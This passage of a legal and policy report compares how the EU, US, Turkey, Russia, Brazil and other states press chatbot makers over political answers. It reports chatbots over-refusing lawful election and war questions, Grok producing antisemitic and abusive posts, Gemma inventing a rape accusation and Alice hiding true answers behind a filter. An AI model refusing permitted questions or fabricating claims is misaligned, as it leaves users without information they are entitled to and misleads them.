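In the Commission's first response to the Auschwitz post, Regnier called Grok's output "appalling" and repeated that X had to act against the risks, according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA, for misleading blue checkmarks, a lack of transparency about advertising and poor data access for researchers. Some American critics called the fine censorship, but it did not penalise anything that Grok or a user had said.

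The European Commission opened formal proceedings on Grok on 26 January 2026, after users had got it to undress women and children in photographs. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether X submitted a risk report before launching them, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). All the examples of illegal content in the announcement are sexual, so it would be wrong to treat the proceedings as a response to Grok's political opinions. Illegal content can also include Holocaust denial, however, so the Commission could still address the political posts.

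The Commission can impose interim measures while it investigates, but heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported in January that the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X was adjusting its filters. In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The Grok case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. Vergnolle sees the case as a test of the whole law, because if the Commission can't act on child abuse images, the most clearly illegal content, it will struggle to act on disinformation.

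### The Dutch test of voting advice

The clearest European evidence about chatbots' political answers comes from the Netherlands and involves no illegal speech. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. Its researchers invented voters whose views matched the positions of particular parties, gave the chatbots their profiles and asked which party suited each voter. They compared the results with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online questionnaires that Dutch voters use to compare parties.

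The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. The authority compared the effect to a vacuum cleaner, because voters on the left ended up at one party and voters on the right at the other. The chatbots hardly ever put the Christian Democrats first, even for voters whose views matched that party's. The Christian Democrats went on to win 18 of the 150 seats.

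The authority blamed the way chatbots work, including training data that nobody can check, and did not accuse the companies of favouring anyone. The test shows that a chatbot can mislead voters without producing anything illegal or offensive, but it did not measure whether real voters followed the chatbots' advice.

The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked providers, without ordering them, to stop their systems from giving it. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but a general chatbot has no such declared purpose, and amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for this category to December 2027. Of these authorities, this one came closest to asking providers to suppress lawful political answers. Its reason was sound, but it could have made a narrower request, that chatbots decline to recommend a party and still explain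 what each party proposes.

### Do vague duties make providers avoid lawful speech?

Free-speech researchers Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, who worked on the comparison of six jurisdictions, have argued that "systemic risk" is too vague. A company that doesn't know what counts as harm to civic discourse, and that could lose 6% of its turnover, has a reason to avoid contentious subjects even if no one has proved that a particular answer was false or harmful.

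Defenders of the DSA point to its safeguards. Article 34 lists damage to freedom of expression as a risk, so a company whose chatbot refuses too many questions should have to report that too. The Commission must publish its decisions, and companies can challenge them in court. But some safeguards fit chatbots poorly. If X deletes a user's post, it must give reasons and offer a way to complain. Those rights probably don't apply when ChatGPT declines a question, because the user has published nothing.

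The critics have some evidence. Before the European elections of June 2024, Google and Microsoft restricted what their chatbots would say about elections. The research group AI Forensics found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked most election questions in English but far fewer in German. The Commission had asked both companies that spring how they were handling the electoral risks of generative AI. But Google applied similar limits in the United States and India, so European law can't be the only cause. In August 2024 Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, wrote to Musk about harmful content hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said its president had not approved the letter. The episode concerned a social network, but it shows that an official can use broad risk duties to apply political pressure.

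The enforcement record supports the law's defenders. The fine against X and the findings against Meta concern deceptive design, transparency and scams, and neither penalises a lawful political opinion. X also left Grok out of three risk reports, which suggests that fear of the law is not making it over-cautious. But X may be unusual, and a firm that has more lawyers and is less willing to risk conflict could be more cautious.

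The courts have not yet ruled on this. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A ruling may not clarify much about political answers, given what the fine was for. Comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after January 2027 would be more informative, though OpenAI may change the model for other reasons at the same time. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the designation will give researchers a right to some of OpenAI's data.

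In the United Kingdom, which has left the EU, the free-speech objection led the government to change the Online Safety Act before it passed. The draft would have made large platforms address some content that was legal but harmful to adults. The government dropped those duties in 2022, and the Act passed in 2023 concentrates on illegal content and on protecting children. It also requires the largest platforms to consider the importance of democratic debate when they moderate posts. Britain has no specific offence of Holocaust denial, but courts have convicted deniers for sending grossly offensive messages.

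The British Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, including Grok on X. It mostly doesn't cover chatbots that only answer one person in private. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

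## How does the US government press chatbot makers when the constitution bars censorship?

The United States has no equivalent of the European rules on systemic risk, and the First Amendment would probably prevent such rules for political speech. It stops federal and state governments from restricting speech because they dislike its viewpoint. Even Holocaust denial, which French judges are investigating in Grok's case, is generally lawful in the US. American officials who object to a chatbot's political answers have instead used conditions on government purchases, consumer-protection law, investigations and letters.

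### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment also protects choices about what to publish. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print a politician's reply, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* it applied the same principle to social networks. Courts have not settled whether the principle covers chatbots. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement* (2026) argues that the principle covers a developer's choices about what a chatbot says, but not AI that screens job applicants, which it treats as conduct rather than speech.

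Officials can also suppress speech without passing a law, by intimidating the company that carries it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Local police usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor withdrew the books. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices.

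In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook some violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would be unlawful coercion. It also said officials may forcefully criticise a view and try to persuade others to follow their lead.

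Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the tone of the message, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. A president who calls a chatbot biased is normally expressing an opinion, but a regulator who says the same thing and hints at a fine is probably coercing the company.

This rule is hard to enforce. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the networks' own policies, had led to the removal of their posts. Chatbot users would have even more trouble showing this, since they rarely know that anyone has changed an answer. The company would know, but it may prefer staying on good terms with the official to suing.

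### Buying only "unbiased" models

The government has much more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It objects to several concepts by name, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism, and sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
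- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order exempts judgments that users can readily see, which makes it partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can apparently keep a contested instruction by showing it to users.

In December 2025, the White House budget director explained how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, agencies can also ask for system prompts, details of filters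 and the results of bias tests.

Agencies can also ask whether a vendor has modified its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. An honest reply could reveal changes made for the Chinese or Indian government. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

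Unlike the Chinese standard, the guidance has no question bank or pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The weak scrutiny matters because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had agreed to supply their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less before the guidance appeared. Under the guidance, agencies should add the new terms to such contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

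The government has been slow to adopt standard contract wording. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Companies asked for more time, and GSA left the clause out of its next contract update, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA published a revised version on 17 June, with a new title about safeguarding data. That version was still a proposal in July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract because a chatbot gave a politically biased answer.

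The law treats purchasing conditions differently from general rules because a government that buys a chatbot is choosing its own tools and often its own words. A company that rejects the terms loses a sale but can still offer the same model to everyone else. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), three digital-rights groups that oppose the administration's wider policy accept that the order may well be lawful for models the government itself buys.

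The constitution limits the conditions that the government can attach to its funding, however. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health groups to adopt its policy on prostitution as their own in return for funding, because the condition reached beyond the programme that the government was paying for. A neutral system prompt for a federal chatbot would not raise this problem, but a demand to retrain the model that everybody uses might.

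### The Federal Trade Commission's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has proposed a policy that would reach far beyond government contracts. In December 2025 Trump ordered the agency to explain how that law applies when states require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded in July 2026 with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

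The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarises the test as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the Commission applies this test to political answers. Companies advertise their chatbots as accurate and objective, and selling a tool that answers questions implies much the same promise. Consumers reasonably rely on that promise, so a company that deliberately steers answers towards an undisclosed ideological goal may be deceiving them.

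Ordinary hallucinations generally don't count, because they result from technical limits rather than intent. A company can also protect itself by disclosing its goal, but the disclosure must be prominent.

The Commission gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to produce "ideologically motivated distortions", perhaps to correct what it sees as historical injustices. Another example is a company that changes its model's outputs under political or public pressure. Read literally, this would cover a company that quietly softened its model's answers about Trump after a Republican official complained. The proposal also covers changes made to comply with state law. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law in its announcement and said that federal law overrides conflicting state law.

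Many public comments were hostile. Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort to Distort* (2026) calls the proposal an unconstitutional attempt to police speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that companies have no undistorted model to depart from, because developers must choose which behaviour to reward before a model is useful as a chatbot. They also object that the Commission treats one side's ideas, such as "equity", as distortions. A future Commission could use the same power against answers about vaccines or climate science.

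The disclosure option doesn't satisfy them either. The government can generally require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, but this option would make a company announce that it puts ideology before accuracy. They compare this to making a newspaper print such a notice about itself.

The Commission's evidence is also thin. The three groups point out that it cites no survey or complaint data on what consumers expect. In its footnotes, the Commission quotes xAI advertising Grok for "unfiltered answers" and Anthropic advertising Claude as safe and accurate, so buyers have some reason to think chatbots differ. The ACLU adds that state anti-discrimination laws such as Colorado's cover decisions like hiring and lending, and that illegal discrimination in those decisions isn't protected speech.

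Sayyed (2026) is more sympathetic in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it aims that users wouldn't expect, but he thinks parts of the proposal depart from the Commission's established approach.

A narrower policy would be easier to defend. If a company advertised a chatbot as neutral but secretly instructed it to favour one party, the FTC could treat the advertisement as an ordinary false claim about a product. It could compare the advertisement with the instruction, without ruling on which political answers are accurate. The three digital-rights groups think a duty to publish system prompts might be constitutional, since the text already exists and publishing it doesn't require the company to take a position.

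The Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the consultation closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) then listed the responses as being processed, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final statement would not be binding law, so the FTC would have to prove its theory in court. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) says that nearly all the proposed statement's examples are hypothetical, and that the one real case concerned ordinary false advertising about what a product could do. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) also calls the premise speculative. A company's lawyers may still advise it to comply, as the Rhode Island distributor did with notices he could legally have ignored.

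### Letters and investigations

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the rankings could violate Missouri's consumer-protection law, demanded internal records on how the companies select or suppress information, and said they could lose their Section 230 protection. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had apparently declined to rank anyone.

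Such a ranking is largely an opinion, so it is a weak basis for a deception claim. But the letters come much closer to coercion than ordinary criticism does, because Bailey could sue and mentioned a penalty. His office had also led the *Murthy* case, in which Missouri accused the Biden administration of pressuring social networks. No lawsuit or published finding against the four companies seems to have followed, and Bailey left for the FBI that September.

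Courts sometimes stop investigations that punish speech. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on X. She found the demand was probably retaliation for that reporting. A chatbot company could make a similar argument if it were willing to sue its regulator.

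In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, was looking for censorship by the Biden administration. He asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not xAI, for their communications with that administration about restricting lawful speech in AI. Jordan did not ask the companies to change any answers, and no chatbot is known to have changed as a result. That September Google's parent company, Alphabet, told the committee that Biden officials had pressed it to remove COVID-19 videos that broke none of its rules, but that pressure concerned YouTube, not chatbots.

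Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, got a much quicker result. In October 2025 she complained to Google about Gemma, one of its open-weight models. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had invented an allegation involving a state trooper and supplied links that did not support it. She asked Google to explain how this had happened and what it would do about political bias, and told the company to shut the model down until it could control it.

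Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. The model itself stayed the same, and developers could still reach it through a programming interface. Anyone who had downloaded it could keep using it.

Blackburn's complaint was stronger than Bailey's because it concerned an invented crime, but she had less power over the company. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), a federal appeals court held that Senator Elizabeth Warren had probably not coerced Amazon by writing to it about a book on COVID-19, partly because a senator cannot punish a company on her own. Google was probably free to refuse Blackburn's demand, but it had little reason to defend a false accusation.

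### The government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that helps people find federal information and services. When users asked about fraud in the 2020 election, which Trump falsely says he won, the chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared a screenshot of the chatbot's statement that Joe Biden had won.

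The next day the chatbot answered the question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". But it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information.

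The change in the answers is well documented, but the cause is not. A new line in the system prompt or a filter on election questions would explain the set phrase and the sudden change. Random variation between answers is less likely, though screenshots can't rule it out. Even a deliberate change would not prove that someone wanted to protect Trump. The timing supports that inference, because the answers changed straight after Democrats had publicised the embarrassing ones. The inflation answer counts against a general order to avoid contradicting him. Officials may instead have decided that a site for government services should stay out of election disputes, which would be an ordinary choice for a new product.

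Even if the White House ordered the change to spare Trump embarrassment, the order would probably not violate the First Amendment. The amendment restricts what the government can do to other people's speech, but the Supreme Court lets the government choose its own messages. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Court allowed a city to decide which monuments to put in its park. Officials can narrow America.gov's answers much as they can edit a press release. But if they pressed OpenAI or Google to give the public the same refusal, the rule against coercion would apply.

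The administration's purchasing policy may be more relevant. Vought requires the models agencies buy to put historical accuracy first, and suggests extra documentation for models that serve the public. The first answer about 2020 fits that standard better than the refusal. But the guidance leaves enforcement to the agencies, so a member of the public who objects can do little more than complain, ask for the records or vote.

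### Does measured bias justify government action?

The administration argues that chatbots lean left, and that a few companies shouldn't be able to build their politics into tools that millions of people treat as objective. There is evidence for the lean. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

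Other methods give different results. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that checked whether models gave equally good help with paired requests from opposing political positions. It scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic used Claude as the main grader, which is a reason for caution. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so neither study is a reliable guide to the current ones.

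Westwood and his colleagues measured how answers look to the American public, while Anthropic measured whether a model treats two sides alike. Neither study tested whether the answers were true. Many Trump supporters might see a correct answer about the 2020 election as slanted, and an answer that gave both parties' claims equal weight would mislead its readers. The executive order requires both truth and neutrality but doesn't rank them for cases where they conflict.

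Retraining a model doesn't settle what counts as neutral. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite research by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who note that even if a representative sample of the public rated a model's answers, the model would probably reproduce that society's current biases. Someone still has to define neutrality, and the groups mainly object to the government doing it.

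In *Moody*, Texas defended its social-media law as a way to correct bias against conservatives. The Supreme Court majority wrote that it was not for the government to "un-bias" private expression. The Court had rejected a similar argument in *Tornillo*, where defenders of a Florida law said that a few owners controlled the press. If judges extend this reasoning to chatbots, the government could still use competition law against a dominant AI company, prosecute false advertising and publish its own tests of political bias.

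## What have Turkey, Russia, Brazil and other states done?

Unlike American officials, Turkish officials who dislike a chatbot's political answers can simply order the company to remove them, under laws they had already used against websites and social networks.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

In July 2025, the same week that Grok made antisemitic posts, it answered users' questions in Turkish with vulgar abuse of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic, and of the Prophet Muhammad. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation and asked a court to block the material, according to Dataconomy's *Türkiye blocks Grok nationwide over alleged insults* (2025). The court agreed on 9 July.

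In Turkey, insulting the president carries up to four years in prison, and other provisions protect Atatürk's memory and religious values. A conviction would require a responsible person, but Internet Law No. 5651 allows content to be blocked regardless of who wrote it. OSW's *Discipline and punish* explains that the grounds for blocking include insults to Atatürk and threats to public security, and that a block can cover a single post. Article 8/A of the law also lets the telecommunications regulator, BTK, block content on national security grounds before a court rules, though a judge must confirm the decision afterwards.

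The Turkish court blocked 50 posts on Grok's X account, citing national security, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*. Early coverage overstated the ruling; Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* reported a nationwide ban on the chatbot. The minister responsible for communications, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said that Turkey had not banned Grok entirely but would if necessary, and that officials would talk to X. Neither X nor Musk commented at first (The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025)).

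The court could single out 50 answers only because Grok had given them in public. Each reply on X is a post with its own web address, which a court can list and X can hide from users in Turkey. The authorities depend on X to do this because connections to the site are encrypted. A Turkish internet provider can tell that a customer is visiting X but not which post the customer is reading, so on its own it could only block or slow down the whole site.

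A private chat has no post for a court to list, so the court would have to order xAI to prevent similar answers in future, or order internet providers to block Grok's own website.

In September 2025 the authorities ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, again under Article 8/A. When Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported the order, internet providers had received it, but X had not hidden the account and people in Turkey could still read it. It is unclear whether X later obeyed. X had been more compliant that May, when it hid the account of Ekrem İmamoğlu, Istanbul's jailed mayor and Erdoğan's main rival, as Global Voices' *Digital censorship and political repression* (2025) describes.

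Obscene abuse is less valuable than criticism, but national security is still a poor reason to block it, because the state must show a specific threat, not just offence. The insult law behind the investigation is also hard to justify by European standards. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by punishing him for Facebook posts about Erdoğan, and told Turkey to bring the law into line with the European Convention on Human Rights.

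### Russia's test for traditional values

Russia tries to influence models before people use them. Its first general law on AI passed the lower house of parliament on 8 July 2026, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the signed text appeared on 26 July. The law covers models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and creates two categories. A "sovereign" model must consist entirely of Russian components, while a "national" one may include foreign parts. The servers and data for both must be kept in Russia. An industry source quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) expected Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and Yandex's as national.

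Models in both categories must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, service to the fatherland and "historical memory". They are about as vague as China's core socialist values. Most of the AI law took effect on 1 September 2026, but the requirements for the two categories apply only from 1 March 2027, according to Xinhua's *俄罗斯国家杜马通过人工智能监管法案* (2026).

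Russia's test of a model's values is still a draft. On 30 November the independent broadcaster TV Rain found a proposed government decree setting out the procedure, which it describes in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). A developer that wants either status would have to disclose the model's architecture and size and give a state research institute, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, unlimited access to the model through a programming interface. The institute would put test questions to the model and compare its answers with reference data, partly using other AI models as graders.

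Unlike China's secret question banks, the Russian test questions would be public, with a new set at most once a year. Outsiders could see which subjects the state cares about. Developers could also train their models to answer those particular questions acceptably without changing much else.

China's tests apply to every chatbot offered to the public, while Russia's would apply only to models that seek official status. In August officials described the procedure as voluntary and said models that pass would get access to state support and public contracts (BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026)). But the law lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may be used, for example in government information systems. Organisations that already use other models in such places can keep them until September 2032, according to *Госдума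 России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026). The test is therefore optional only for companies that sell solely to private customers.

Russian officials considered harsher rules for foreign chatbots and dropped them. A March 2026 proposal from the digital ministry could have led to bans or restrictions on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to United24 Media's *Russia Proposes Restrictions on Foreign AI Models Like ChatGPT and Gemini*. By June the government had removed the ban on "cross-border" AI, along with a duty to train models only on Russian data (ComNews' *Правительство представило новую версию закона об ИИ* (2026)). Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister, said the government was not considering any bans on foreign models and that private companies could use whatever technology they liked (Ferra.ru's *Вице-премьер Григоренко* (2026)).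 President Vladimir Putin has since expressed more suspicion, saying that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly suggests those values to people and that Russia must control how its own models behave.

People in Russia have difficulty using foreign chatbots, in large part because the companies themselves restrict access. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (December 2026) reported that new rules at Anthropic had cut off up to 90% of Russian users' Claude accounts.

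The Russian state may have interrupted access to ChatGPT in September. Users in 27 regions complained that it had stopped working. The Moscow Times' *В России могли начать блокировку ChatGPT* (2026) describes tests from five places in Russia, in which connections to ChatGPT's main address broke before they reached OpenAI's servers, while other OpenAI addresses still worked. This pattern suggests filtering on Russian networks, but access returned within hours and no official order is known. The interruption could have been a trial block or a mistake.

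### How Yandex's chatbot answers

Russian officials have complained about chatbots that avoid political questions, as well as about foreign influence. In 2024 Valery Fadeyev, who heads the president's human rights council, criticised the Russian chatbots Alice, made by Yandex, and Marusia, made by VKontakte. Both refused to discuss the legal status of the occupied Donetsk and Luhansk regions, or the killing of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha in 2022. Fadeyev found that ChatGPT did answer, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward". A Russian company therefore risks public criticism from officials if its chatbot avoids such questions, but answering them wrongly risks punishment under wartime speech laws.

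Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the Ukrainian research project Policy Genome, tested Alice and five other chatbots on seven facts about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In *I tested Russia's AI*, he reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin claims in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the English questions. Its Russian answers included the false claim that the Bucha massacre was staged.

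These percentages are based on very little data. The study had 126 answers in total, and the 86% figure is six out of seven, according to Res Publica. One different answer would have changed it by 14 percentage points. The results also differ from an earlier study. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat refused very often when asked about political figures in Russian. The difference doesn't show that Yandex changed its policy, because the studies used different questions, and YandexGPT is a model while Alice is a finished product.

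Samokhodskyi's best evidence is a screen recording in which Alice, asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, wrote a correct answer and replaced it with a refusal seconds later. He concludes that "the system knows the truth" and that its makers programmed it to hide the truth. The recording suggests that a separate filter checks finished answers, much as in some Chinese apps. It doesn't explain the false answers in Russian, which might come from training on Russian media, or show whether the state asked for the filter. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, his description of the method, says that the study does not aim to prove intent or causes.

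He also argues that Western companies help Yandex by withdrawing from Russian-speaking markets. This concern is reasonable, because a Russian speaker who can't open ChatGPT or Claude has fewer ways to discover that Alice's account of Bucha is wrong.

### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil's rules protect an election rather than a leader or an official version of history. On 2 March 2026, seven months before the general election, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) adopted Resolution 23.755, much of which deals with synthetic media. Richter (2026) reports in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the judges unanimously banned posting modified content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

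The resolution also prohibits chatbots from recommending, ranking or giving opinions about candidates and parties, even when a user asks. In April, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was despite the ban, according to *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), an AFP report published by The Star.

TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) then required online services to draw up plans for preventing risks to the election and complying with the court's rules. It names generative AI and chatbots alongside social networks and search engines. Such plans suit chatbots better than takedown orders do, because they can cover how a chatbot handles the election as a whole.

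In March, before the rule took effect, the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) asked chatbots whom to vote for, and it repeated the exercise in May. Its second report, *Boca de IA* (2026), is part of a federal prosecutors' case file, so prosecutors had independent evidence to compare with the companies' assurances. It is unclear whether the court penalised any provider during the October campaign.

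There is a good case for restricting chatbots' voting recommendations. In the Dutch test of 2025, chatbots sent voters to the wrong parties. Brazil's rule is temporary, and because it treats every candidate alike, it doesn't let a government protect itself from criticism.

The ban on opinions is much harder to justify. Brazilian newspapers may publish editorials in favour of a candidate, so the court holds chatbots to a stricter standard. Facts and opinions are also not always easy to tell apart. If a user asks whether a candidate's corruption conviction makes her promises on public spending less credible, a cautious company may block the question, and the voter may not learn about the conviction. A rule limited to recommendations and rankings would avoid most of these problems.

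A provider could also question the court's authority, because Brazil's elections law lets the TSE issue instructions for applying the law but doesn't let it restrict rights or create new penalties. The court could reply that it is applying existing rules on fair campaigns to a new technology. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a review by Brazilian civil-society researchers, finds both important advances and problems in the resolution as a whole.

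### South Korea, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates

In February 2025 South Korea's intelligence service publicly criticised DeepSeek for giving different answers about disputed culture and history depending on the language of the question. When asked in Korean, the chatbot described kimchi as Korean, but when asked in Chinese, it said the dish came from China. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app the same month over its handling of personal data, though coverage sometimes links the suspension to the intelligence service's criticism. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

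Vietnam has broader rules. Its 2018 cybersecurity law banned people from distorting history or denying "revolutionary achievements" online, and its AI law, in force since March 2026, prohibits using AI to create or spread fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. A prosecutor could try to apply these laws to a chatbot that contradicts the Communist Party's account of the war, although no such case is well known.

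The UAE Media Council announced in September 2025 that people need official approval to depict national symbols or public figures with AI. The rule seems aimed mainly at images and video, and at the people who make them. A chatbot's written answer about a ruler more likely falls under the country's general laws on insults and rumours.

Indonesia and Malaysia are not in the comparison below because they blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual images only.

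### The jurisdictions compared

The last column covers political answers only. "Before" and "after" refer to a chatbot's release.

| Jurisdiction | Protected subject | Instrument | Stage | Has a chatbot been the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Leaders, elections, religious peace | Advisories, informal pressure, takedown notices | Mostly after | Yes: Bard, Gemini and Grok |
| China | Party rule, national unity, official history | Filing, mandatory tests, content rules | Before and after | Yes: all chatbots offered to the public |
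| European Union | Fundamental rights, elections, whatever national law protects | Risk duties under the DSA and AI Act | Before and after | Yes: questions to X about Grok; ChatGPT's designation |
| Germany | Minorities, Nazi crimes, personal and organisational reputation | Criminal law, court injunctions | After | Yes: Grok, over Campact |
| France | Memory of the Holocaust | Criminal investigation | After | Yes: Grok |
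| Poland | Politicians' honour, national history | Insult and memory laws, complaint to the Commission | After | Yes: Grok |
| Netherlands | Fair elections | Public warning, non-binding request | After | Yes: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat |
| United Kingdom | Groups protected from illegal hatred; democratic debate | Online Safety Act | Mostly after | No known case |
| United States | "Ideological neutrality", accuracy | Purchasing conditions, proposed FTC policy, letters | Before and after | Yes: chatbots from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta |
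| Turkey | The president, Atatürk, religious values | Insult laws, blocking orders | After | Yes: Grok |
| Russia | "Traditional values", official account of the war | AI law, draft values test, public criticism | Before official status; criticism after | Yes: Alice and Marusia, through criticism |
| Brazil | Fair elections | Electoral court rules, compliance plans | After, during the campaign | Yes: the rules name chatbots |
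| South Korea | National culture and history | Public criticism | After | Yes: DeepSeek |
| Vietnam | National security, revolutionary history | AI and cybersecurity laws | Mostly after | No known case |
| United Arab Emirates | National symbols, public figures | Approval requirement for AI depictions | After | No known case |

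## Do one country's speech restrictions change what chatbots say to people elsewhere?

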